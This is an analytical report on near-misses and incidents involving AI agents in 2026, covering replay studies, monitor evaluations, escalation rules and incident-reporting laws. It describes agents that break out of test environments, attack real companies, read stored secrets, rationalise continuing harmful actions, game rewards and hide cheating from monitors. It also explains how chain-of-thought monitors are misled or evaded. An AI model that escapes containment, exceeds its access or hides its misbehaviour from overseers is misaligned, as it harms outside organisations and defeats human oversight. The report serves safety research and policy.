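Every rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests 20 replays per row. If so, the gap between 45% and 40% is a single replay, and the zero in the last row is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. The fall from 90% to 40% is too large to be chance. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", in which a few turns of the model's own activity can override an instruction.

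Opus 4.7 differed in that it already accepted that its target was a real company. When Anthropic asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes in 75% of answers, but it always conceded that it had none when then asked who had authorised it. It questioned its authorisation unprompted in only 1.5% of replays. It interacted with the company's system in 69% of unedited replays, though in most of these it only read pages or data. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and a message from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero. These percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version, in which case the true rate after the operator's message could still be as high as about 6%.

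So the same clue can matter a great deal for one model and not at all for another. A log entry that "the agent noticed that the target was real" would have suggested that the internal model might stop during its run, but would have meant very little in Opus 4.7's.

Anthropic has less confidence in resampling than in reading the agents' reasoning and questioning them. The made-up tool results may be unrealistic, and a replay that starts late in a run inherits all the harmful behaviour before that point. Graders also make mistakes, and people could not check all their verdicts. Comparisons between versions of a replay are the most trustworthy results, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient usually affects both versions. The difference between 0% and 100% in the internal model's replays is therefore more reliable than the 5.5% figure.

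Replays can also compare models. In single-turn replays from the step at which Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, the newer Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Opus 5 every time. But when Opus 5 took over the internal model's run just before the attack on the neighbouring machines, it nearly always went ahead with the attack. Both tests have a model continue a run that another model began, so they may not show what it would have done from the start.

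Anthropic therefore also ran whole exercises from the beginning in a simulated environment. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. The exercises can't show how often these models would mistake real systems for fake ones. The rates are also probably higher than they would be in a fixed test, because the model running the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

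### Did the activations reveal hidden doubt?

Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic used two tools to check whether the model's activations were consistent with this. One, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a paragraph of English. The other, the template lens (T-lens), scores how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

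The T-lens found representations of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. For 44 of the 234 actions (19%) in which the agent referred to a simulation, the autoencoder's paragraphs indicated that something was real, although the agent's surrounding text did not. For instance, when the agent wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page, the paragraph described a real one.

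Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the agent had doubts it did not express. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and single-word scores are hard to interpret. The 19% figure also has no control like the one for the T-lens, so it is unclear how often the autoencoder would describe a simulated page as real. Even if "real" is an accurate reading, it might reflect only the web page in front of the agent, which was real, rather than a belief the agent was setting aside. Fomin and colleagues found the same problem with probes, which mostly detected the situation rather than the upcoming action.

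The tools also produced signs of rationalisation. In 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 described its actions as harmless, the autoencoder repeatedly generated phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that these phrases may simply describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

Anthropic asked the internal model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said no, but in 210 of those it continued with the task, usually arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210 contained a stable sign of rationalisation, while answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped contained none. This comparison may rest on very few answers. If the second group was just the remaining 15, there would be about a 48% chance of finding no signs in it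 even if they were equally common in both groups.

None of this provided an early warning, because Anthropic ran the tools on stored traces after the harm was done. The fresh copies of Mythos 5, which had only the text of the tool results, gave a much stronger indication that the internet was real.

### The monitor that believed Mythos 5

Anthropic tested several existing monitors on the first three incidents. Its released models have filters against hacking. Claude Code, its programming product, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks each proposed action before it runs. A third monitor uses Opus 4.8 to read traces afterward, and a second stage filters what it flags.

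| Monitor | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on released models | Would block | Would block | Would block |
| Auto mode, share of actions denied | 55% | 66% | 7% |
| After-the-fact monitor, with the agent's reasoning | Caught it, flagging about 50% of actions in the attack | Probably missed it, flagging about 1% | Caught it |
| After-the-fact monitor, without the reasoning | – | Flagged about 50% | Flagged nothing |

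The after-the-fact monitor missed the incident that worries Anthropic most. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted this and treated the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

Mythos 5 apparently wasn't trying to fool anyone, since Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no sign that the agent was explicitly aware of being misleading. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can therefore go wrong just because that reasoning has led to a mistaken conclusion. OpenAI's estimate that its chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the Hugging Face attack a day early may not apply to such cases, because many of the agents in that attack wrote openly that they were out of bounds.

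Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would not solve the problem. The monitor caught the internal model only because the model eventually recognised and described the harm it had done. The model's tool calls alone looked like an ordinary exercise, which may also be why auto mode denied so few of them.

An overseer could run the monitor both ways and investigate if either version raises an alert. This would have caught all three incidents, but it would also produce more false alarms. In the earlier example of 10 million runs and a 1% false positive rate, a second version with the same rate could add as many as 100,000 more false alerts. Reviewers could start with runs like Mythos 5's, in which the actions look bad but the reasoning excuses them.

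The filters on released models have perfect results in the table, but they respond largely to the situation the agent is in. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions describe a hacking exercise. Even when they scored only the agents' actions, they flagged over 40% of turns in each run, including many before the agent reached the internet. Anthropic uses neither these filters nor auto mode in hacking tests because they would flag too much permitted work.

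After the incidents, Anthropic built monitors to block escapes from test environments, and it reports that they catch this behaviour reliably. It gives no detection or false positive rate, and the monitors, like OpenAI's improved one, were designed with hindsight. At the time of the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

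### Searching 481 million transcripts

The first search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. It began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

The search had missed a batch of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the batch in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, which is now investigating the incidents independently. The batch included the Opus 4.6 incident from January. A better monitor would not have helped, because the search never included these runs. OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap, covering nearly all of its coding traffic but not its hacking tests.

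Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and left 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to read. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

This is only partly reassuring, because finding four known cases is a weak test of a search, especially when its designers knew about them. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four (0.5⁴). The second stage also used a model to read other models' transcripts, so an agent's mistaken argument could in principle have misled it, although it did find the Mythos 5 run.

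The search also did not count near-misses. In a separate review of recent internal tests, Anthropic found that models had used various configuration mistakes in their test environments without compromising any outside system. If a case must harm outsiders to count as an incident, at least some of these would be near-misses. Anthropic has not published how many there were.

### How far a quiet record reassures

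Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July, nine days before Anthropic found the first incidents. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

METR published its assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld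 from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during its checks.

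Their doubts about the monitoring affect how much anyone can infer from a lack of alerts. Suppose an overseer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent has made a serious attempt to cross the line in the past year. If the monitoring would have caught such an attempt 90% of the time, a year without alerts lowers the chance to about 1%. If it would have caught one only 30% of the time, the chance is still about 7%. Anthropic's record contained no sign of the January break-in for about seven months.

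Safety that comes from limited capabilities is also temporary. If an agent has done no catastrophic harm mainly because it couldn't, its record is weak evidence of how a more capable successor would behave, even one with the same training and monitors.

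## What an alert should trigger, and the risk of training against it

In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff correctly traced a network scan to agents in a hacking test and then let the test continue. That decision would be harder to defend under the rules the company published in August.

### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

Under these rules, as OpenAI describes them, monitors examine agents' reasoning and tool calls, and staff should be notified within 30 minutes of the discovery of concerning activity. The most serious alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that such an alert is false.

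The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The June responders had already confirmed what the agents were doing, so they could not have dismissed the alert as false. But the rule covers only the most serious alerts, and OpenAI might have rated an internal scan as less serious.

The rule would have made a clearer difference on 19 July, when agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets in the five and a half hours before staff began stopping them. If the agents had read them at a steady pace, a pause after 30 minutes would have cut the number to about 86, though 86 stolen secrets could still do serious damage.

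Most near-misses would fall below the top severity level. In August, OpenAI was still developing its levels, which are meant to cover attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents, and circumvention of other companies' security controls. The failed attempt to get online on 8 May would have qualified, because attempts count. OpenAI had not yet published which response each level requires, so an attempt might result in someone being paged or only in a log entry.

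Staff also need a way to stop the agents. OpenAI was building tools to halt evaluations by type of agent or task, and to end them automatically if nobody answered a page. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, so the human decision is now the slowest step.

Anthropic removed that delay for one kind of alert. Its new classifier looks for agents that aggressively probe or escape a test environment, or unexpectedly get internet access. Anthropic says the classifier blocks a flagged action before the tool call runs, ends the task and only then alerts a person. This order suits tests, where somebody can repeat a run that a false alarm stopped. It would suit an agent in a hospital or bank less well, because stopping halfway through a job can itself do harm.

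### Matching the response to the near-miss

A pause is one of several possible responses. The electricity supplier from the earlier examples might use them like this:

| Response | Near-miss that calls for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | The agent changes the right customer's bank details once without looking up the identity check | Nobody may ever read the entry |
| Review it | The agent skips the same check in several runs | It takes up a person's time |
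| Narrow the agent's permissions | A filter blocks an email containing customer records | Staff must approve some legitimate emails |
| Pause the agent | After the block, the agent looks for another way to send the records | All its other work stops |
| Retrain the model | The behaviour persists across tasks, despite new instructions | It is slow, and it may hide the signal |

A near-miss's severity should depend on what would have happened without the safeguard, as it does in the nuclear regulator's scoring. Recurrence matters because a single skipped check may be chance, but the same skipped check in 20 runs points to a fixable cause. An agent that tries a second route after being blocked gives better evidence of its goal than one that stops at the first error message.

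The right response to an alert depends on how easily both the harm and the response can be undone. Suppose a pause costs the supplier $100 in delayed work and a leak of customer records costs $200,000. Pausing is worthwhile if more than one alert in 2,000 would otherwise end in a leak. A short pause can therefore be justified even if nearly all of the monitor's alerts are false, though a month of retraining would not be. If the agent had instead put a wrong phone number in a customer's file, which anyone could correct later, a log entry would be enough.

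Changing the instructions is often easier than any of these. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside the scope of its hacking exercise. In preliminary experiments, the software and instructions from OpenAI's coding product cut this tendency to less than 1% of the level with the sparse instructions used for research models. But an instruction can become less effective during a run. Anthropic found that its reminder to Mythos 5 stopped working within a few turns.

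A near-miss can also become a test for later models. On 20 July, the day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reported that a model trained for long-running tasks had failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had not caught (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). The company said it paused access and built new tests from the failures.

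### What has triggered pauses so far

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided workload by workload what could restart. OpenAI also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. *Managing frontier AI risk* reports another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

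Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after its own incidents, and stopped training in higher-risk environments for several weeks. A training environment is a set of tasks and the software that scores them. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but Anthropic was keeping some environments closed until a person had reviewed them.

In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people outside their task. It suspended its riskiest hacking tests and set conditions for resuming them: it would first tighten internet access, add live monitoring and reconsider how it designed the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most evaluation work resumed around 1 October, after those changes.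 Conditions set in advance make it harder to restart simply because a deadline is near. OpenAI had repaired the known faults before its restart on 7 July, but nobody had required it to find out why agents were exploiting them.

All these pauses followed an agent's actual violation or failure. The closest case to a pause based on an early sign came in February, when Anthropic noticed its Mythos Preview model writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even in tasks that had never mentioned one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to a version that predated these habits, changed the environments and resumed, losing three days of training. If the company had noticed the habits after release, it would have had far more to undo.

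### Reviewers who check and still miss the fault

Escalation rules rely on the person who receives an alert to judge it correctly. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar assumption with 36 people who each supervised a coding agent through six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the supplied checks, and in two it contained a "silent defect", an error that the checks missed. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

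The 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results went as follows:

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Participant did some extra checking | 65 |
| Checking addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| It produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect by other routes, bringing the total to 28 of 71, or 39%. In one task, the agent's code left out refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the total should have been zero.

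Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases in which they missed the defect, so confidence was a poor sign of whether a review had worked. Time was more informative. Successful reviews took 10.8 minutes on average and unsuccessful ones 5.8, though some of the difference may be time spent fixing the defect.

A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people produced those 11 cases, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Feedback seems to have helped more. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the increase.

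The tasks tested whether people could find errors in code, whereas an overseer of agents must decide whether an action broke a rule. But an unchecked success is hard to catch for the same reason, because the result looks right. The study suggests giving reviewers a specific question, such as "did the agent look up the identity check before this change?", instead of asking whether the run looks fine. A supplier could also slip known near-misses into reviewers' queues and tell them afterwards what they missed.

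Professional reviewers make similar mistakes. Anthropic found that its staff had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer.

### Delay and slowly weakening controls

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined how oversight can fail even when every part of it works as designed. They applied methods from aviation and other safety-critical industries to an imaginary AI company based on real companies' public documents. One hazard they identified is that the command to stop an agent comes after the damage is done. The warning may have waited in a queue, or staff may have recognised the danger but needed approval to act.

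Safeguards can weaken gradually, without any single decision being the cause. Staff may grant exceptions to an agent's permissions and never withdraw them. They may also delete monitoring rules that have produced only false alarms, while each reviewer has to cover more runs. Each change seems reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressure to work faster, so safeguards that should back each other up weaken together.

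If a rule detects something that happens once a year on average, it will have nothing to detect in about 37% of years. A team that deletes every rule without a true alert in the past 12 months could therefore easily remove one that protects against the worst outcome. It should test each such rule on a staged violation before deciding whether to delete it.

Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies track the time from alert to intervention, and the number and age of permission exceptions. They had no access to any company's records, so they show how controls could erode but not how often they do. They also found that public documents described a power to pause or restrict agents without naming who held it. OpenAI's August plan promises to settle who may make such decisions.

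### When the alarm becomes a training target

If a near-miss keeps recurring, a developer could retrain the model by penalising it whenever a monitor raises an alert. This would probably make alerts rarer, but the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the behaviour or by hiding it from the monitor. The number of alerts would fall in both cases, so the developer couldn't tell from the fall alone which had happened.

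Training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide its misbehaviour, as Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) showed in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. A reasoning model they were training on programming tasks learned to cheat, for example by making the program exit before all the tests had run. A second model, GPT-4o, detected 95% of cases of the main kinds of cheating when it could read the chain of thought, compared with 60% when it could see only the actions. The researchers then added the monitor's verdict to the reward. A little of this training improved the model's behaviour. After more of it, the model still cheated at a significant rate but stopped writing down its intention, so the monitor no longer detected the cheating.

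The result can reverse as training continues. Suppose, for example, that a model earns one point if its program passes the tests and the monitor raises no alert, and zero otherwise.

| What the model does | Passes the tests | Avoids an alert | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 40% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Cheats and writes out the plan | 90% | 5% | 0.045 |
| Cheats without writing out the plan | 90% | 90% | 0.81 |

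At first the model knows only the first two strategies, and the penalty makes honest work the better one. Once it finds the third, hidden cheating, by chance, further training pushes it towards that. If the monitor caught 60% of hidden cheating instead of 10%, hidden cheating would earn only 0.36, less than honest work.

The outcome therefore depends on how well the monitor detects the behaviour after the model starts to hide it. Experiments with activations fit this explanation. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to help decide which answers a model should learn to prefer. With one training method, some models learned to evade the detector and deceived in over 85% of cases. The same method produced honest models if the detector caught enough of the lies, or if training kept the model close enough to its original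 behaviour.

In *RL-Obfuscation* (2025), Gupta and Jenner rewarded models directly for evading probes. Probes that scored each token separately were highly vulnerable, and a model that learned to evade one often evaded others of the same type. Probes that combined information from the whole text were harder to evade. So activations are harder to disguise in some cases, but training against a probe is not safe merely because the probe reads activations.

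The pressure can also be accidental. Anthropic discovered this spring that, because of software setup mistakes, a fraction of its training runs had rewarded models partly on their chain of thought, which it normally avoids for fear of teaching models to hide their reasoning. OpenAI's August plan includes more reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour during training. These could endanger its monitoring if they use the chain of thought that the monitors also rely on.

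### Fixing the task and keeping monitors apart

In the invented example, the developer could repair the tests so that cheating no longer passes. Neither open nor hidden cheating would then earn any reward, so training would not favour hiding it. The task must also be possible to complete honestly. If honest work always fails, even open cheating, at 0.045, earns more reward than honesty, and training favours cheating from the start despite the penalty.

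Anthropic spent about a month on such repairs. In April it froze its training environments, flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and exploitable scoring, and reinstated them only once they were fixed. To test what such flaws could do, Anthropic later trained a large model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several released models.

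This is good evidence that flawed tasks can cause serious misbehaviour, because the comparison includes the same model before the training. It does not show that repairing tasks removes all such behaviour, and Anthropic acknowledges that some flawed environments still pass its checks.

Developers can also keep some monitors out of training, so that a model is never rewarded for avoiding them. This requires more than not penalizing flagged runs. If a developer discards every run the monitor flags and trains on the rest, the remaining cheats are the ones the monitor missed, and rewarding those teaches the model to cheat undetected. When Anthropic put its new classifier into training environments, it modified the classifier to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

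Even a separate monitor has some influence on the model if the developer uses it to choose which version to keep, but much less than if its verdicts were used as a reward. Choosing one of eight versions conveys at most three bits of information about the monitor (log₂ 8 = 3), whereas a reward based on its verdict in each of a million runs could convey up to a million bits. A developer can reasonably use a separate monitor to decide when to roll back training, as long as it does not do so often.

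### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Monitors may get worse even if a developer never trains against them. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how well OpenAI's models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write. Better basic training and some design changes improved the first ability, and reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase the second. Both measures are imperfect proxies, but the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

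AISI reported the same trend on 2 December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, compared with a previous best of about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

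In another experiment, AISI told models to try to escape from a simulated test environment while a monitor watched only their actions. In the least protected version, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. In about another 20%, it tried but failed or set off an alert. The monitor's alerts could have come only from this last group, so a log of them would have left out every unnoticed escape.

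The models were following instructions, so these results measure ability, not how often agents would try on their own. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. 凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

A monitor may not understand a model's written reasoning, even when the model could not solve the problem without it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes such monitoring failures in four Qwen and Gemma models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly publish a small set of indicators, so that outsiders can track the decline in monitorability and developers have more reason to prevent it.

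### What test awareness does to near-miss counts

Models also increasingly notice that they may be in a test. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs. A model can consider this without believing it, and even believing it doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour. But according to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

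Anthropic looked for signs that Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested affected what it did. In 43% of the audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked this awareness to a specific choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

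An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can lower or raise its near-miss count. Suppose an agent has a near-miss in 5% of runs when it believes the situation is real and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it becomes suspicious in 90% of test runs instead of 30%, its near-miss rate in tests falls from 3.8% to 1.4%, although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed. By contrast, Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack in replays when told the situation was real but not when told it was simulated, so greater suspicion of tests would raise its count.

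Weaker monitoring also distorts the count, always downwards. Suppose a monitor that detects 90% of near-misses logs 90 in March. A new model then arrives that is harder to read, and the detection rate drops to 40%. If the monitor logs 60 near-misses in September, the true number has risen from 100 to 150 even though the logged count has fallen.

An overseer who wants to compare the two months therefore has to measure the detection rate again whenever the model changes. They can do this by running the monitor on stored traces that contain known near-misses. No agent is running during this test, so no agent can recognise it as one. Some traces have to come from the new model, because old traces would overstate the monitor's performance if the new model hides its reasoning better.

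## Incident databases and reporting laws

A company that logs its own agents' near-misses can fix its safeguards, but other companies learn nothing from those near-misses unless the record reaches them. Aviation addressed this problem with confidential reporting. For AI agents, the reporting channels at the end of 2026 are two public databases, a few laws and some voluntary arrangements. Most near-misses would not be reported through any of them.

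### One breach in two databases

Human editors maintain the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection in which each entry describes one event and links to reports about it. *Incident 1604* covers the Hugging Face breach and draws on 12 public reports, including company statements, newspaper articles and a reconstruction by outside researchers. An event can normally become an entry only after it has been reported elsewhere, unless it is a "variant", which has the same causes, harms and AI system as a case already in the database.

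The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies events from news reports. It labels an event an incident if an AI system led to harm, and a hazard if the event could plausibly lead to harm. A near-miss could therefore be recorded as a hazard, but only after the news had reported it.

The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* classifies the breach as an incident because it disrupted "critical infrastructure" and caused actual harm. A language model wrote that reasoning, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the content of its incident monitor as its official view. Critical infrastructure usually means power grids, hospitals and the like, so the label is a poor fit for a company that hosts AI models.

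Neither database could have recorded the signals of May and June in time to be useful. OpenAI's staff saw agents using the internet without permission around 26 May, but the first public report was Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, 51 days later. The variant exception would not have helped, since there was no earlier case to match. OpenAI published the sightings in August, but the timeline in the AIID entry still began in early July even after its editor had added a finding from 25 September. The entry also links to a New York Times article about two OpenAI employees who had warned executives about security months before the breach. That warning reached the database only because journalists found out about it.

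Some definitions would exclude near-misses even if they were public. The City of San José's AI incident plan counts "near harm", in which an outside factor prevented harm that could easily have happened. But it excludes cases where the factor was a safeguard installed to prevent that harm. The electricity supplier's rejected email would count if the attachment was too big, but not if a filter against data leaks had blocked it. This exclusion keeps the filter's routine successes out of the log, but it also hides how often the agent depends on it.

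### What the laws require

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that define it) without authorization, and this leads to death or injury;
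- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last category can apply when nobody has been harmed, and its threshold is high. A catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A California State Assembly analysis shows that lawmakers deliberately narrowed the bill by limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

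State officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This fits the law's text, since the agents broke into an outside company but caused no known death or injury. The deception category comes closest, because many of the agents hoped to fool the scorer of their test, but it would have been hard to show that this demonstrated a catastrophic risk. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

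New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislators won both changes in negotiations with the governor, whose own proposal had followed California's rules.

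The "reasonable belief" wording helps when a developer is unsure what happened, but not with a near-miss, where the developer may know exactly what happened and that nobody was hurt. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that New York uses essentially the same definition as California, as does Illinois, whose law also starts in 2027 with a 72-hour limit. In Fischer and Presta's assessment, no agent's escape from a test has yet clearly met that definition.

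The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, but the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident must involve death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property, and the breach arguably involved none of these. The European Commission has clarified that serious incidents include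 cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The breach could also qualify if the AI Office adopted the OECD monitor's classification of Hugging Face as critical infrastructure.

| Rule | Deadline | Does an attempt without harm qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only if the model deceived its developer and this demonstrated a higher catastrophic risk |
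| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent risk | Essentially as in California |
| EU AI Act and code | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | No, under the Act's definition |

If California had required developers to report any agent that got onto the internet without permission, OpenAI would have had to report the 26 May sighting by 10 June, a month before the breach. Under New York's deadline, the report would have been due on 29 May. But it would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. SB 53's reporting section, as reproduced on the legal research site CounselStack, requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review reports and allows it to pass them to other officials, but doesn't give it the power to stop a test.

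A developer's report needs only four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. California will publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. The totals may show a trend in serious harm, but other developers are unlikely to learn from them which safeguard to check.

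### Reporting without a legal duty

In October, three American agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published a much broader definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether or not they affect an outsider. A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

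By these definitions, the failed attempt to get online on 8 May was probably a near-miss, and the internet access that staff saw around 26 May was already an incident. OpenAI could have reported both before anyone broke into Hugging Face. The practices include notifying the government and, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), provide channels for sharing both near-misses and incidents with the three agencies.

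The agencies exclude actions that result from an attacker's instructions, such as commands hidden in a web page. If the contractor who asked the electricity supplier for its customer list was a fraudster, the agent's blocked email might not count as a control near-miss. The supplier should log it anyway, because the agent tried to send the records.

A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, went further the same month and said developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. But Fischer and Presta point out that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such escapes, so it is uncertain what would happen to a company that did not report one.

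Companies also have an agreement to share information with each other about exploitable flaws, unauthorized access to models, and dangerous capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). An agent that probes its own firewall does not clearly fit any of these categories. As of November 2025, it was unclear how companies used the agreement. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed sharing incident information as future work.

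Anthropic voluntarily reported an unusual case in October. It had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Between May and August, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. These count as near-misses if the incident to be prevented is a visa decision based on false information, but as violations if it is submitting anything to a live government site.

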